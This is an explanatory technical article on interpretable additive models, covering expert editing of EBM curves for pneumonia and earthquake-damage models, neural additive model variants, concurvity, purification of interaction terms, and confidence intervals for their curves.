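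Wang and colleagues worked with a physician to use the tool on a newly trained version of the pneumonia model. They set the asthma effect to zero, smoothed an abrupt rise in predicted risk between ages 81 and 87, and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to that of slightly younger ones. The last edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The tool also showed that women were overrepresented among the 28.

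Such a small loss is only partly reassuring, because a change that affects 28 people can hardly move an average over 5,000, whether it is good or bad. For asthma, accuracy on the old records is also the wrong test, because those records contain the treatment effect that the edit is supposed to remove.

Experts can also disagree about what needs correcting. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model in which applicants with almost no debt looked slightly less likely to repay. Five found this reasonable, since such applicants may have little experience with credit. Two of those five still removed the pattern, one because the company would want a consistent trend and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. One participant worried that the tool would let anyone add whatever relationship they liked to a model.

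### Correcting a model of earthquake damage

A case from March 2026 shows a larger loss of accuracy. In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) modelled lateral spreading, in which an earthquake weakens wet soil and the ground slides sideways. They used data on 7,291 sites from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, and five features, including groundwater depth, shaking strength and distance to the nearest river.

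Two curves contradicted basic soil mechanics. Groundwater less than 0.7 metres down lowered the predicted risk, although shallow groundwater leaves more of the soil soaked. Shaking above 0.51 g, about half the acceleration of gravity, also lowered it. The researchers traced the groundwater problem to sparse data, since only 21 training sites had such shallow water and the ground had spread at just two of them. They suspect the other 19 did not spread because of their soil type, which was not one of the model's inputs.

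Hsiao and colleagues fitted smooth S-shaped curves to the parts of the groundwater and shaking curves that they trusted. They replaced the river curve with a single step, because a riverbank gives the soil an open side to slide towards only when the river is close. They also corrected parts of three heat maps. Accuracy on the test sites fell from 80% to 75%, and AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.80. XGBoost reached 84% and 0.92 with no corrections. The edits fixed 56 wrong predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, mostly by adding false alarms.

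One of the predictions the edit spoiled was for a site 90 metres from a river, where the ground shook hard but did not spread. The original model correctly predicted no spreading because its term for river distance and shaking contributed −3.7 to the log-odds. After the edit, the term contributed +3.2 and the prediction was wrong. Hsiao and colleagues regard the original prediction as correct for the wrong physical reason and consider the overall loss acceptable.

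That judgment is harder to defend for the Christchurch model than for asthma. A hospital that acts on the pneumonia model changes the treatment its predictions depend on, but a prediction about the ground doesn't change the soil. The unedited model may therefore be the better guide to other sites in Christchurch. The edited one might do better in a city with different soils, but Hsiao and colleagues tested both only on Christchurch.

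Correcting a model can also cost money. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* describes an explainable boosting machine that adjusts a wind farm's output to help balance the electricity grid. The researchers rebuilt it, keeping only effects that an expert could justify. In simulations, the average penalty for deviating from planned output rose from €0.36 to €0.63 per megawatt for each 15-minute period, compared with €3.22 with no control.

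### A readable association is not a cause

The asthma graph showed only that patients with asthma died less often, after accounting for the other features. None of the 46 features recorded intensive care. The explanation that these patients received more intensive care came from people who knew how hospitals treat asthma. Caruana and colleagues state it as fact without giving figures, while Wang and colleagues say only that earlier and more intensive care *could* be the reason. Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading the curves as causal, because adding or removing features would change them.

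The pattern attracted attention because it was the opposite of what doctors would expect. Suppose another illness triples the odds of death at home, but extra care in hospital reduces the increase to 20%. On the log-odds scale, the illness would contribute 0.18 instead of 1.10. The graph would still show it raising the risk, so a reviewer would probably approve it, yet the model would badly underestimate the danger of sending these patients home. Reading the curves can therefore reveal a hidden cause only when it produces an implausible shape.

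### Could a plot of a black box have shown it?

A post-hoc method could probably have found the asthma pattern in the neural network, for example by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" in each patient's record and averaging the change in predicted risk. Such a method worked in the earthquake work, where Hsiao and colleagues applied SHAP to a random forest and to XGBoost. The plots showed the same implausible effect of strong shaking that they had seen in the explainable boosting machine.

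However, if a network rated asthma as protective in older patients and harmful in younger ones, the two effects could cancel out in the average, and the plot would show no effect. The analyst could draw separate plots by age, but the effect might depend on some other combination of features, and no fixed set of plots would cover them all. The additive model has only 56 terms, which together determine every prediction. It is also easier to repair, because an expert can change its terms directly, which a plot of a network doesn't allow.

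This advantage depends on someone reading all the terms. Caruana and colleagues also trained an additive model with 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they examined only the six terms that added most to the patient's risk. A pattern like the asthma effect could go unnoticed in the remaining terms.

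## Neural additive models: one small network per input

The additive formula works with any method that can learn a curve. In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues replaced the boosted trees with small neural networks, one for each feature. The network for age receives only a person's age and returns one number, the contribution of age. The model adds up the contributions and a constant, as an EBM does. The team, which included Caruana and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, published the paper at a conference in 2021.

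William Potts proposed networks with this structure in 1999. They typically had one to five units per feature, and a person had to study plots to decide where to add more.

### Training every curve at once

A neural network consists of layers of units. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function, usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The standard feature network of Agarwal and colleagues has three layers of 64, 64 and 32 units and uses about 6,400 adjustable numbers to produce a single curve.

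Training a neural additive model changes all of its curves together, whereas boosting changes one at a time. The computer takes a batch of 1,024 cases, predicts their outcomes and measures the error. It then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure, called gradient descent, works only if the model is differentiable, meaning that the output changes smoothly enough with the weights for these effects to be calculated.

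For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard measure of error changes with each contribution at a rate of p − y, the predicted probability minus the actual outcome. This is the residual from boosting with its sign reversed. Every feature network receives the same signal because the model adds their outputs, and each network adjusts its curve around the case's value for its feature.

### Why ordinary units miss jumps

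Real curves can have sharp jumps. The MIMIC-II dataset contains records of intensive-care patients, including a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood. Doctors often don't measure this in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled the gaps with the average, 332. The predicted risk of death therefore drops abruptly at 332. A tree can isolate that value with two thresholds, but a smooth curve blurs the drop, so a reader may never notice the fault in the data.

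Agarwal and colleagues tested whether networks can learn such shapes. They chose 100 evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1, gave each a random probability, and used it to draw 100 yes-or-no labels for that input. The networks had to memorise the resulting jagged line. A network with 1,024 ReLU units learned a fairly smooth curve instead, and so did one with three layers. The failure disappeared when each training step used all the data rather than a small batch, so the networks could represent the line but didn't learn it with ordinary small-batch training.

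Their remedy was the exp-centred unit, or ExU:

h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

Here w and b are the adjustable numbers, and f is a ReLU that stops rising at a fixed cap. The exponential makes steep slopes easy to reach. Training starts with w around 3 to 4, and at w = 3.5 the slope is about 33. With a cap of 1, the output climbs from 0 to 1 as x increases by 0.03, then stays level. Raising w by 0.7 doubles the slope. An ordinary unit would need a weight of 33 to rise as steeply, and training usually starts with much smaller weights.

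ExU units fitted the jagged line much better than ordinary units, but they made little difference on real data. When Agarwal and colleagues tuned their models on five datasets, ordinary units did better on three. *NODE-GAM* (Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg, 2021) compared both kinds of unit on the remaining two datasets. On MIMIC-II, averaged models reached an AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases, of 83.0% with ExU units and 82.9% with ordinary ones. On credit card fraud, the figures were 98.0% and 97.4%.

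### Keeping the curves from fitting noise

A unit that can make a jump anywhere can also fit random noise. Agarwal and colleagues add two penalties to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = average of [error + λ1 · (1/K) Σ f_k(x_k)²] + λ2 · (size of the weights)

K is the number of features, and λ1 and λ2 set the strength of the penalties. The λ1 term pulls every contribution towards zero unless the data support it. The λ2 term, called weight decay, discourages large weights.

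Training also leaves out random parts of the model at each step. Dropout omits hidden units, so no jump in a curve can depend on a single unit. The fraud model used a dropout rate of 80%. Feature dropout omits whole feature networks, which encourages the model to spread an effect across features with overlapping information. Tuning set the feature dropout rate to zero on four of the five datasets, so those models lacked this protection against effects shifting from one feature's curve to another's.

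Agarwal and colleagues average 20 models, each trained on a different random split of the training data. As with the bagged versions of an EBM, the result is still one curve per feature, and the individual curves usually differ most where cases are scarce. In tests by Chang and colleagues, averaging raised AUC by about half a percentage point on MIMIC-II and credit card fraud but made no difference on COMPAS.

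### One prediction by hand

Suppose a lender's model has two features, income in thousands of dollars (x) and the number of late payments (m), and that training has produced these invented networks with two ReLU units each:

f1(x) = 0.8 − 0.04 · max(0, x − 20) + 0.03 · max(0, x − 50)

f2(m) = −0.6 + 0.5 · max(0, m) − 0.4 · max(0, m − 2)

The constant is −1.5. For an applicant with an income of $30,000 and three late payments, the income network returns 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the payment network returns −0.6 + 1.5 − 0.4 = 0.5. Adding the constant gives a total of −0.6, which corresponds to a default probability of about 35%. With no late payments, the payment network would return −0.6, making the total −1.7 and the probability about 15%.

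Someone who had only the two graphs and the constant could read off 0.4 and 0.5 and get the same answer. A real feature network has thousands of weights, but it still turns one number into one number. Two networks with different weights that produce the same curve give every applicant the same contribution, so nobody needs to read the weights. The graph must cover every value that occurs in the data, because a plot through too few points could miss a narrow spike.

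Readers can interpret a curve only if they know what its input represents. In the fraud dataset, all the inputs except time and amount are mathematical mixtures of the original ones because of the card company's confidentiality rules. The model's curves for these mixtures are exact, but nobody outside the company can interpret them.

### Accuracy in 2020 and 2021

Agarwal and colleagues compared their model with five others on four datasets. The full neural network had ten layers of 100 units and could combine features freely. Higher AUC and lower error are better.

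| Model | Intensive-care deaths (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California house prices (error) | FICO credit scores (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
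| Full neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The two additive models performed almost equally well. Both were much more accurate than linear regression on house prices and credit scores, where the neural additive model cut the error by about a fifth. The full network cut the house-price error by a further 12%, probably because the effect of location on price depends on latitude and longitude together. In an additive model, a longitude curve that raises predicted prices around San Francisco also raises them in rural districts far to the north.

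These results all come from carefully tuned neural additive models. Zschech and colleagues found that, with default settings, the method was often the least accurate of those they compared. The black-box models in the table also predate the tabular foundation models that now lead the public rankings.

### What gradient training adds

A neural additive model that only matches an EBM in accuracy needs some other advantage to be the better choice. Agarwal and colleagues point to tasks that are awkward for boosted trees, such as multitask learning, in which one model learns several related predictions. Each feature gets several small networks, and each task uses its own weighted sum of their outputs, so there is still one curve per feature for each task.

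An ordinary neural additive model trained on the COMPAS data from Broward County learned a higher risk of re-arrest for Black defendants than for white or Asian ones. A multitask version predicted re-arrest separately for men and women. The men's curves looked much like those of the ordinary model. Compared with men of the same group, the multitask model gave Black women a lower risk and white and Hispanic women a higher one. Whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour mattered almost twice as much for women as for men.

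AUC rose only from 0.716 to 0.723 for women and from 0.735 to 0.737 for men, well within the variation between test splits. An EBM could also express such differences, with heat maps that combine sex with each other feature. Multitask learning is more clearly useful when the tasks are different outcomes and data are scarce. On six artificial tasks built from shared curves, with 2,500 training cases, it cut the average squared error from 1.083 to 0.712, close to the minimum of 0.694 set by the added noise.

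The COVID-19 example uses gradients more directly. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to estimate how much each treatment would help a particular patient. Nobody can observe that benefit, because each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't, so there are no known values to fit trees to in the usual way. They instead used the neural additive model's outputs as the parameters of a second formula, which predicts the risk of death under a given treatment. Training compares that prediction with the patient's actual outcome and passes the error back through the formula to adjust the curves.

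In data on more than 3,000 patients, the estimated benefit of anticoagulants fell as a blood marker of inflammation rose, while that of glucocorticoids, which suppress inflammation, rose slightly. This fits medical expectations, but Agarwal and colleagues don't say that treatments were randomly assigned, so the curves may partly reflect which patients doctors chose to treat, as with asthma in the pneumonia data. Their claim that no other nonlinear additive model suits this use is too strong, because gradient descent can also train splines inside a larger formula.

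Gradients also let a model learn from cases without known outcomes. Chang and colleagues hid 15% of the feature values, trained an additive model to fill them in, and then trained it further on the few cases with outcomes. This pretraining raised AUC by up to 6% in relative terms, and the pretrained model beat the EBM on three of six datasets.

### Adding pairs of features

The original neural additive model has no terms for pairs of inputs, which is a serious limitation for data such as hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. Rentals peak at commuting times on working days and around midday on other days. The model has only one curve for the hour, so it cannot show both patterns.

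The NODE-GAM model of Chang and colleagues builds its curves from decision trees with soft thresholds, which send part of each case down each branch, so gradient descent can adjust the thresholds gradually. Each tree starts with a mixture of features, which training narrows to one, or to two if the model includes pairs. Adding pairs cut the error in predicting bicycle rentals from 100.7 to 49.8 rentals per hour. XGBoost reached 49.2 and an EBM with pairs 50.1, but an unrestricted version of NODE-GAM's trees reached 36.2. On five large datasets, NODE-GAM's error was on average 3.6% lower than that of the EBM with pairs.

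Adding pairs also changed the single-input curves. Without pairs, NODE-GAM, an EBM and a spline model all showed rentals rising as the temperature fell below about 11°C. With pairs, NODE-GAM no longer showed this implausible rise. But pairs make the model much longer. NODE-GAM's total of 67 terms matches 11 curves, all 55 possible heat maps and the constant.

In *GAMI-Net*, Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020) try to limit the number of curves and heat maps. They train a network for each feature and remove those that barely improve accuracy on held-out data. They then add networks for up to 20 pairs of features, allowing a pair only if at least one of its features still has a curve, and prune again. To keep an effect from shifting between a curve and a heat map, a penalty discourages the heat map from repeating what the curve already shows.

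On bicycle rentals, GAMI-Net's error was 53.7, compared with 100.2 for a spline model without pairs and 57.5 for an EBM with 20 pairs. A reader of the GAMI-Net model would have 9 curves and 20 heat maps to inspect. Pruning helped more on artificial data with 100 features, only six of which mattered. GAMI-Net kept six curves and two heat maps, while the EBM kept 100 curves and 20 heat maps. GAMI-Net was also far more accurate on this data, but the function used to generate it was smooth, which favours networks over an EBM's step functions. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) addresses the same problem by adding feature selection to neural additive models.

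BAM, the model by Koike behind the *Titanic* example, also simplifies the terms themselves. Every term is a single hill or valley over two features:

f(z) = a · exp(−d²/2)

Here a is the height, and d is the distance from the centre, scaled by a separate width in each of four directions. Eight numbers describe the whole shape. With 15 such terms, BAM had an error of 66.0 on bicycle rentals, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without pairs and 49.4 for an EBM with the default number of pairs. With 13 features, that default allows 65 heat maps in addition to the 13 curves. On California house prices, BAM did worse than even the EBM without pairs, with an error of 0.589 against 0.550. The result of training BAM also depends on the random starting point, so Koike ran it ten times for each test split and kept the version that fitted the training data best.

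### Prototypes inside a curve

*ProtoNAM* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2024; published in 2025) returns to the problem of smooth curves. The model learns a set of representative values, called prototypes, for each feature. These are single numbers, such as a longitude, rather than image patches as in a prototype network. Each prototype has its own straight line, and the model blends the lines according to how close the input is to each prototype. The blending narrows during training until only the nearest prototype's line counts, which lets the curve change abruptly. The result passes through up to four layers, each learning a correction to the layers before it, much as in boosting.

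The longitude curve for California house prices then showed a sharp dip near 117.7° west. Xiong and colleagues traced it to Laguna Woods Village, a large retirement community that restricts who can live there. The dip was fainter in the EBM and hardly visible in the ordinary neural additive model.

ProtoNAM's error on house prices was 0.553, compared with 0.572 for the ordinary neural additive model and 0.559 for the EBM, and it adds no curves for the reader to inspect. The prototypes contributed little to this improvement. Removing them raised the error only to 0.555, whereas removing the layer-by-layer corrections raised it to 0.568.

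### From curves to bands

In *Neural Additive Experts* (February 2026), the same researchers, Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, relax the additive form. They give each feature several small networks, called experts, that take only that feature as input. A gate takes all the features as input and sets the weight of each expert. If two experts return 0.4 and −0.2 for a house's longitude, the contribution can lie anywhere between those numbers, depending on the latitude and the house's other features. A graph of the contribution therefore shows a band instead of a single curve. The contribution for any new house stays within the band, because a weighted average can't fall outside the values it averages.

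A penalty on disagreement between the experts controls the width of the band. Xiong and colleagues measure its effect by calculating the share of variation in each feature's contribution that comes from that feature's own value, then averaging over the features. A strictly additive model scores 1. On house prices, their recommended setting scored 0.56 with an error of 0.451. A strong enough penalty brought the score to 1 but raised the error to 0.582. That is slightly worse than an ordinary neural additive model, so the gain in accuracy came from giving up additivity.

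The table compares errors on the California data, which have eight features, using figures from the two papers by Xiong and colleagues.

| Model | Error | What there is to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | 0.572 | 8 curves |
| EBM without pairs | 0.559 | 8 curves |
| ProtoNAM | 0.553 | 8 curves |
| EBM with pairs | 0.492 | 8 curves, up to 28 heat maps |
| NODE-GAM with pairs | 0.476 | 8 curves, up to 28 heat maps |
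| Neural Additive Experts | 0.451 | 8 bands and the gate |
| XGBoost | 0.443 | no readable form |
| ProtoNAM with pairs | 0.438 | 28 heat maps |

Xiong and colleagues treat one plot per feature as the full explanation of their newer model, and present this as an advantage over heat maps, whose number grows with the square of the number of features. But the bands in these plots do not determine a prediction by themselves. A reader also needs the gate to find where in its band each contribution falls, and for eight features the gate has 64 sets of weights, one for each combination of a feature it reads and a feature it affects. Xiong and colleagues can plot the effect of one pair by ignoring the rest of the gate, but a prediction uses all of it. ProtoNAM with pairs was more accurate on these data, and its 28 heat maps are tedious to read but leave nothing out.

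## When equally accurate additive models give different explanations

An additive model's curves show exactly how it computes its predictions, but a second model can fit the same data equally well with different curves. Chang and colleagues studied this problem in their 2021 comparison of training methods, *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* They trained nine kinds of additive model, all without pairwise interaction terms, on ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The datasets ranged in size from 457 heart patients to 284,807 card transactions.

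The nine models were the EBM, a version of it that used only greedy boosting, two versions of XGBoost with one split per tree, a spline model, three forms of logistic regression, and the fused lasso, which penalises every step in a curve and so produces flat curves with few jumps. Five of the nine had almost the same average AUC over the ten datasets, between 86.4% and 86.6%. XGBoost with deeper trees, which can combine features, also reached 86.6%.

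### Different accounts of the same arrests

The COMPAS data from Broward County cover 6,172 defendants and six features. The greedy EBM had an AUC of 74.5%, the spline model 74.3% and the fused lasso 74.2%. These differences are smaller than the variation between test splits, which was about 1.5 points. The greedy EBM's curve for race was almost flat, but the other two models showed a clear effect. For length of stay in jail, the spline's curve rose strongly, while the fused lasso's was flat.

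The greedy model's flat curve for race doesn't show that the data is free of racial bias, because features correlated with race, such as postcode in Chang and colleagues' example, can carry the same information. An auditor who saw only this model might still conclude that the data contained no such bias.

They also found that models relying on few features can do worse for small groups. They measured error with cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong probabilities most. On COMPAS, the greedy EBM's error was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and the same for white defendants, but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. Removing race from the ordinary EBM raised its error by 0.1% overall and 6.1% for Asian defendants. A greedy learner favours the features that reduce total error most, and a feature that matters mainly for a small group hardly changes the total.

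The COMPAS evidence is thin. It covers only 31 Asian defendants, and the greedy model did better than the ordinary one for the 11 Native Americans. The income data have larger groups, and there the greedy model's error was 5% higher for white people, 7% higher for the 311 American Indians and Eskimos, and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the census listed as "other". InterpretML's current defaults include greedy steps, so the ordinary EBM's advantage in this study may not hold for them.

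Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based models. They ranked five methods on six properties and added up the ranks. The EBM came first with 12.5 and XGBoost second with 13, ahead of the fused lasso (17), splines (22) and logistic regression (25.5). The order depends on which properties are included, and the EBM ranked first on one of them, spreading the prediction over many features. In another test, the researchers generated outcomes from known curves and checked how closely each method recovered the curves. On a scale from 0 to 100, the fused lasso's worst-case score averaged 54, XGBoost's 52, the EBM's 38 and the spline's 35. Methods tended to do best on curves generated by their own kind of model.

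In the intensive-care data, the EBM's risk curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above those round numbers. But when they generated outcomes from a smooth curve, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. Some of the apparent treatment effect may therefore come from the method.

### Moving credit between two features

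Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once from the application form (x1) and once from the tax return (x2), and the two figures always agree. Then for any function g,

f1(x1) + f2(x2) = [f1(x1) + g(x1)] + [f2(x2) − g(x2)]

because g(x1) and g(x2) cancel. The table shows three models of the log-odds of default, with a third of the applicants in each income group.

| Model | Form income: low, middle, high | Tax income: low, middle, high | Sum |
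|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0, −0.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, −0.6 |
| B | 0.3, 0, −0.3 | 0.3, 0, −0.3 | 0.6, 0, −0.6 |
| C | 1.0, 0, −1.0 | −0.4, 0, 0.4 | 0.6, 0, −0.6 |

All three models give every applicant the same prediction, but model A ignores the tax return, and model C has a curve on which a higher taxed income raises the risk. Centring doesn't help choose between them, because every curve in the table already averages zero. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either, because the models differ only for someone whose two income figures don't match. An applicant with a low income on the form and a high one on the tax return gets 0.6 from model A, 0 from model B and 1.4 from model C.

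Statisticians call this problem concurvity. It arises when one feature is predictable from a function, possibly a curved one, of the others. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of functions g1 to gp and a constant c, not all zero, such that

c + g1(x1) + … + gp(xp) = 0

for every case in the data. Anyone can add this sum to a model without changing a prediction, but the curves change.

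The problem may not show up in a table of correlations. In one test, Siems and colleagues drew x1 from a normal distribution centered at zero and set x2 to its absolute value. The two features are uncorrelated, yet x1 determines x2 completely. The outcome equaled x2, but a neural additive model used both features, and their contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

Real features seldom match perfectly, so moving credit between them usually reduces accuracy, but the loss can be very small. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, created data in which the outcome depends directly on three features, one of which is almost exactly the square of a fourth feature. A neural additive model had an error of 0.528 with the three true features and 0.539 with the fourth as a substitute. Noise accounts for 0.5 of each error, and results varied by about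 0.01 between runs, so an analyst could hardly tell from the error alone which set was right.

Flexible models make this worse. In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) explain that on a limited sample, one feature's network can reproduce another feature's contribution at every training point. The model can then shift credit between the two features without changing the training error, so its predictions can stabilize while the individual effects remain arbitrary.

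When the data do not determine how to split credit between features, the split depends on the training method. An EBM's cyclic boosting gives two equally informative features similar credit. A greedy method gives more credit to whichever is slightly stronger, and the weaker one may end up with a flat curve. This could explain much of the disagreement about race, although Chang and colleagues did not separate this effect from the methods' different tendencies to produce smooth, flat or jagged curves.

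### Moving credit between a pair and its curves

Pairwise terms add another ambiguity, even when the features are unrelated. Suppose a lender's model adds 1 to the log-odds of default only when an applicant has both a low income and late payments, and the four combinations of income level and payment history are equally common. The first two rows of the table show two ways to write this model.

| Version | Constant | Low income: no, yes | Late payments: no, yes | Pair term: neither, income only, late only, both |
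|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the pair | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Spread out | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, −1, −1, −1 |
| Purified | 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | −0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.25 |

The two versions make identical predictions. In the first, neither feature has an effect of its own. In the second, each appears to raise the risk by one point, and the pair term subtracts one point whenever at least one of them is present.

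Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose a rule that determines the split. A pair term may contain only what its two single curves cannot express, so every row and column of its heat map must average zero. Purifying the first version starts with the low-income applicants, whose two pair values, 0 and 1, average 0.5. Moving 0.5 to the income curve leaves −0.5 and 0.5. The columns for late payments now average −0.25 and 0.25, and these amounts move to the payment curve. Centring the income curve then moves 0.25 to the constant and gives the third row. Purifying the second version gives the same result.

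The averages depend on who is in the data. If only one applicant in ten paid late, regardless of income, the step in the purified income curve would shrink from 0.5 to 0.1, although the model's predictions would not change. A lender who publishes purified curves therefore has to state which population they describe. Lengerich and colleagues found that the choice of population changed the size of some effects, and occasionally their sign, in models of the COMPAS data.

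Purification also corrected a misleading heat map in a model of California house prices. Before purification, the map of latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. That model was a version of XGBoost that learns single and pair effects together. An EBM fits its single curves first, so purification has less to move, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure, still changed noticeably in an EBM of intensive-care deaths. Purification doesn't help with the lender's two income columns, because it only moves effects between a pair's heat map and the single curves for the same two features.

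### A penalty on overlapping contributions

Siems and colleagues address concurvity during training. They add a penalty for contributions that rise and fall together:

loss = prediction error + λ · average of |Corr(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j))| over all pairs of features

Corr is the ordinary correlation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With two identical features, the penalty pushes the model to use only one, and which one depends on the random starting point. When the features had a correlation of 0.9 and only one affected the outcome, the model usually chose that one.

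Siems and colleagues trained 60 neural additive models with the penalty and 60 without it on the California housing data. Without the penalty, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, as in model C. The penalty made both contributions small and hardly changed the curve for median income. It also raised the average error from about 0.58 to 0.64. This 10% increase is larger than the whole gap between the single-curve models compared earlier on these data, though Siems and colleagues consider accuracy well preserved.

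The penalty made each feature's importance more consistent overall, but for longitude and latitude the runs fell into two clusters. The penalty tends to select one feature from such a pair, and the choice can differ from run to run. Someone who saw only one run couldn't tell. Zhang and colleagues call the choice between identical features arbitrary, and they show that contributions can remain nonlinearly dependent after the penalty has reduced their correlation.

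Pfeuffer and colleagues object that removing the correlation changes what the effects mean. Suppose age and blood pressure both raise the risk of stroke, and older people tend to have higher blood pressure. Their true contributions are correlated, so a model that makes them uncorrelated must get at least one of them wrong. The penalty is therefore more useful to readers who want a short, stable account of the predictions than to those who want to know how much each feature matters.

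### Agreement where data are dense

*The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, July 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The loss measures how far an ordinary neural network is from being additive. It swaps the value of one feature between two cases and checks whether the sum of the two predictions changes, which never happens in an additive model.

Di Cecco also fitted additive models to the California data in four ways: a neural additive model, separate networks trained in turn on each other's errors, one shared network that reads a single feature at a time, and boosted trees with one split each. The four curves for median income coincided over the whole range, and those for house age, latitude and longitude coincided where data were plentiful. The curves differed at extreme values of features such as average rooms per household, where only a handful of districts determine the curve. When Di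 Cecco trained an ordinary network with a growing penalty on interactions, its curves moved towards the same shapes.

Di Cecco infers that if two methods disagree where data are dense, at least one has not finished training. The COMPAS models are a likely exception. They disagreed about race in a dataset with 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants, but concurvity allows fully trained models to differ even with that much data. Di Cecco acknowledges that average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so agreement on their curves may partly reflect a shared preference for smooth shapes. Di Cecco also compares curves on only one dataset.

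### What a confidence interval covers

EBMs already come with error bounds from bagging. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, published in January, give a method with a mathematical guarantee. They replace the growing sum of trees with a running average:

new curve = ((b − 1)/b) · old curve + (λ/b) · new tree

Here b is the boosting round and λ is the learning rate. After many rounds, the height of the curve at any value converges to a weighted sum of the training outcomes. Its random error follows a bell curve in large samples, so the weights and the amount of noise determine the width of the interval.

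A 95% confidence interval is meant to contain the true height of the curve at one value of the feature. If researchers repeatedly collected new data and refitted the model, about 95% of the intervals would do so. A prediction interval is meant to contain a new person's outcome, and is much wider because it also accounts for the noise in individual outcomes. A reproduction interval is meant to contain the result of refitting the model to an independent dataset, and is about 1.4 times as wide as the confidence interval.

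The guarantee assumes that the true relationship is additive and that the features don't overlap too much, so it doesn't cover the lender's two income columns. It also applies only to numerical outcomes. Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes, such as default or death, to future work.

On artificial data with 5 to 20 features, 95% intervals from 250 refitted EBMs covered only 29% to 51% of the targets, while the new method's intervals covered about 95%. This comparison probably makes refitting look worse than it is. The EBM's error barely rose as features were added, which suggests that most of the error was noise in the outcomes and that the test counted how many individual outcomes fell inside the intervals. Refitting measures uncertainty about the model, not noise in the outcomes, so its intervals should miss many individual outcomes. The new method was also less accurate than the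 EBM, with an error of 0.66 against 0.51 for 5 features and 1.00 against 0.58 for 20.

Neither kind of interval shows when an effect has a misleading cause. With enough patients, an interval around the asthma effect in the pneumonia model would be narrow and entirely below zero.

### Which explanations are cheap to compute

Even once the curves are settled, some questions about a prediction are hard to answer. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove which explanations a computer can always find in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the hard ones, no method can always do this unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

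Suppose a model predicts default when the total score is at least 0. The model's constant is −0.2, and an applicant's contributions are 0.9 from income, 0.6 from payments and 0.1 from age, for a total of 1.4. If the lowest possible contributions are −0.8, −0.5 and −0.1, changing income can lower the total by 1.7, payments by 1.1 and age by 0.2. Changing income alone can therefore reverse the prediction. Income is also sufficient for the prediction, because with income fixed the other two can lower the total only to 0.1. These checks require only the lowest and highest point of each curve, which a computer can use to rank the features by how far they could move the total.

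| Question | Features with a fixed list of values | Neural additive model with continuous features |
|---|---|---|
| Which smallest set of features guarantees the prediction? | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set of features whose change could reverse it? | fast | hard |
| What are the SHAP values of a numerical prediction? | fast | hard |
| What are the SHAP values of a yes-or-no decision? | hard | hard |
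| Can this feature ever change a decision? | hard | hard |

A computer can check every point on a curve when the feature has a fixed list of values, but a neural network's curve over a continuous feature may have a narrow peak anywhere. Splines have simple formulas for their peaks, so a computer can answer the first three questions quickly for them even when the features are continuous. Bassan and colleagues group boosted trees with neural networks, but a finished EBM is a table of bins, so its highest and lowest values are easy to look up.

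SHAP values are easy to compute for a numerical prediction because, with independent features, each value is the feature's contribution minus that contribution's average. A yes-or-no decision adds a cut-off, so computing them requires counting how many combinations of features fall on each side. Explaining the log-odds instead avoids this difficulty. Rounding the model's numbers also helps when the features have a fixed list of values. These are worst-case results, and a model with six features may be easy to search completely. The results support part of the case for additive models, since the first three questions are hard for ordinary networks and tree ensembles even when every feature has a fixed list of values.

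### Checking a curve before relying on it

The simplest way to check whether the explanations differ is to refit the model several times, with different random seeds and different samples of the data, and draw all the curves on one graph. Averaging the curves can hide the differences. If latitude has a strong effect in half the models and longitude has a strong effect in the other half, the average shows a moderate effect for each, which few of the individual models contain.

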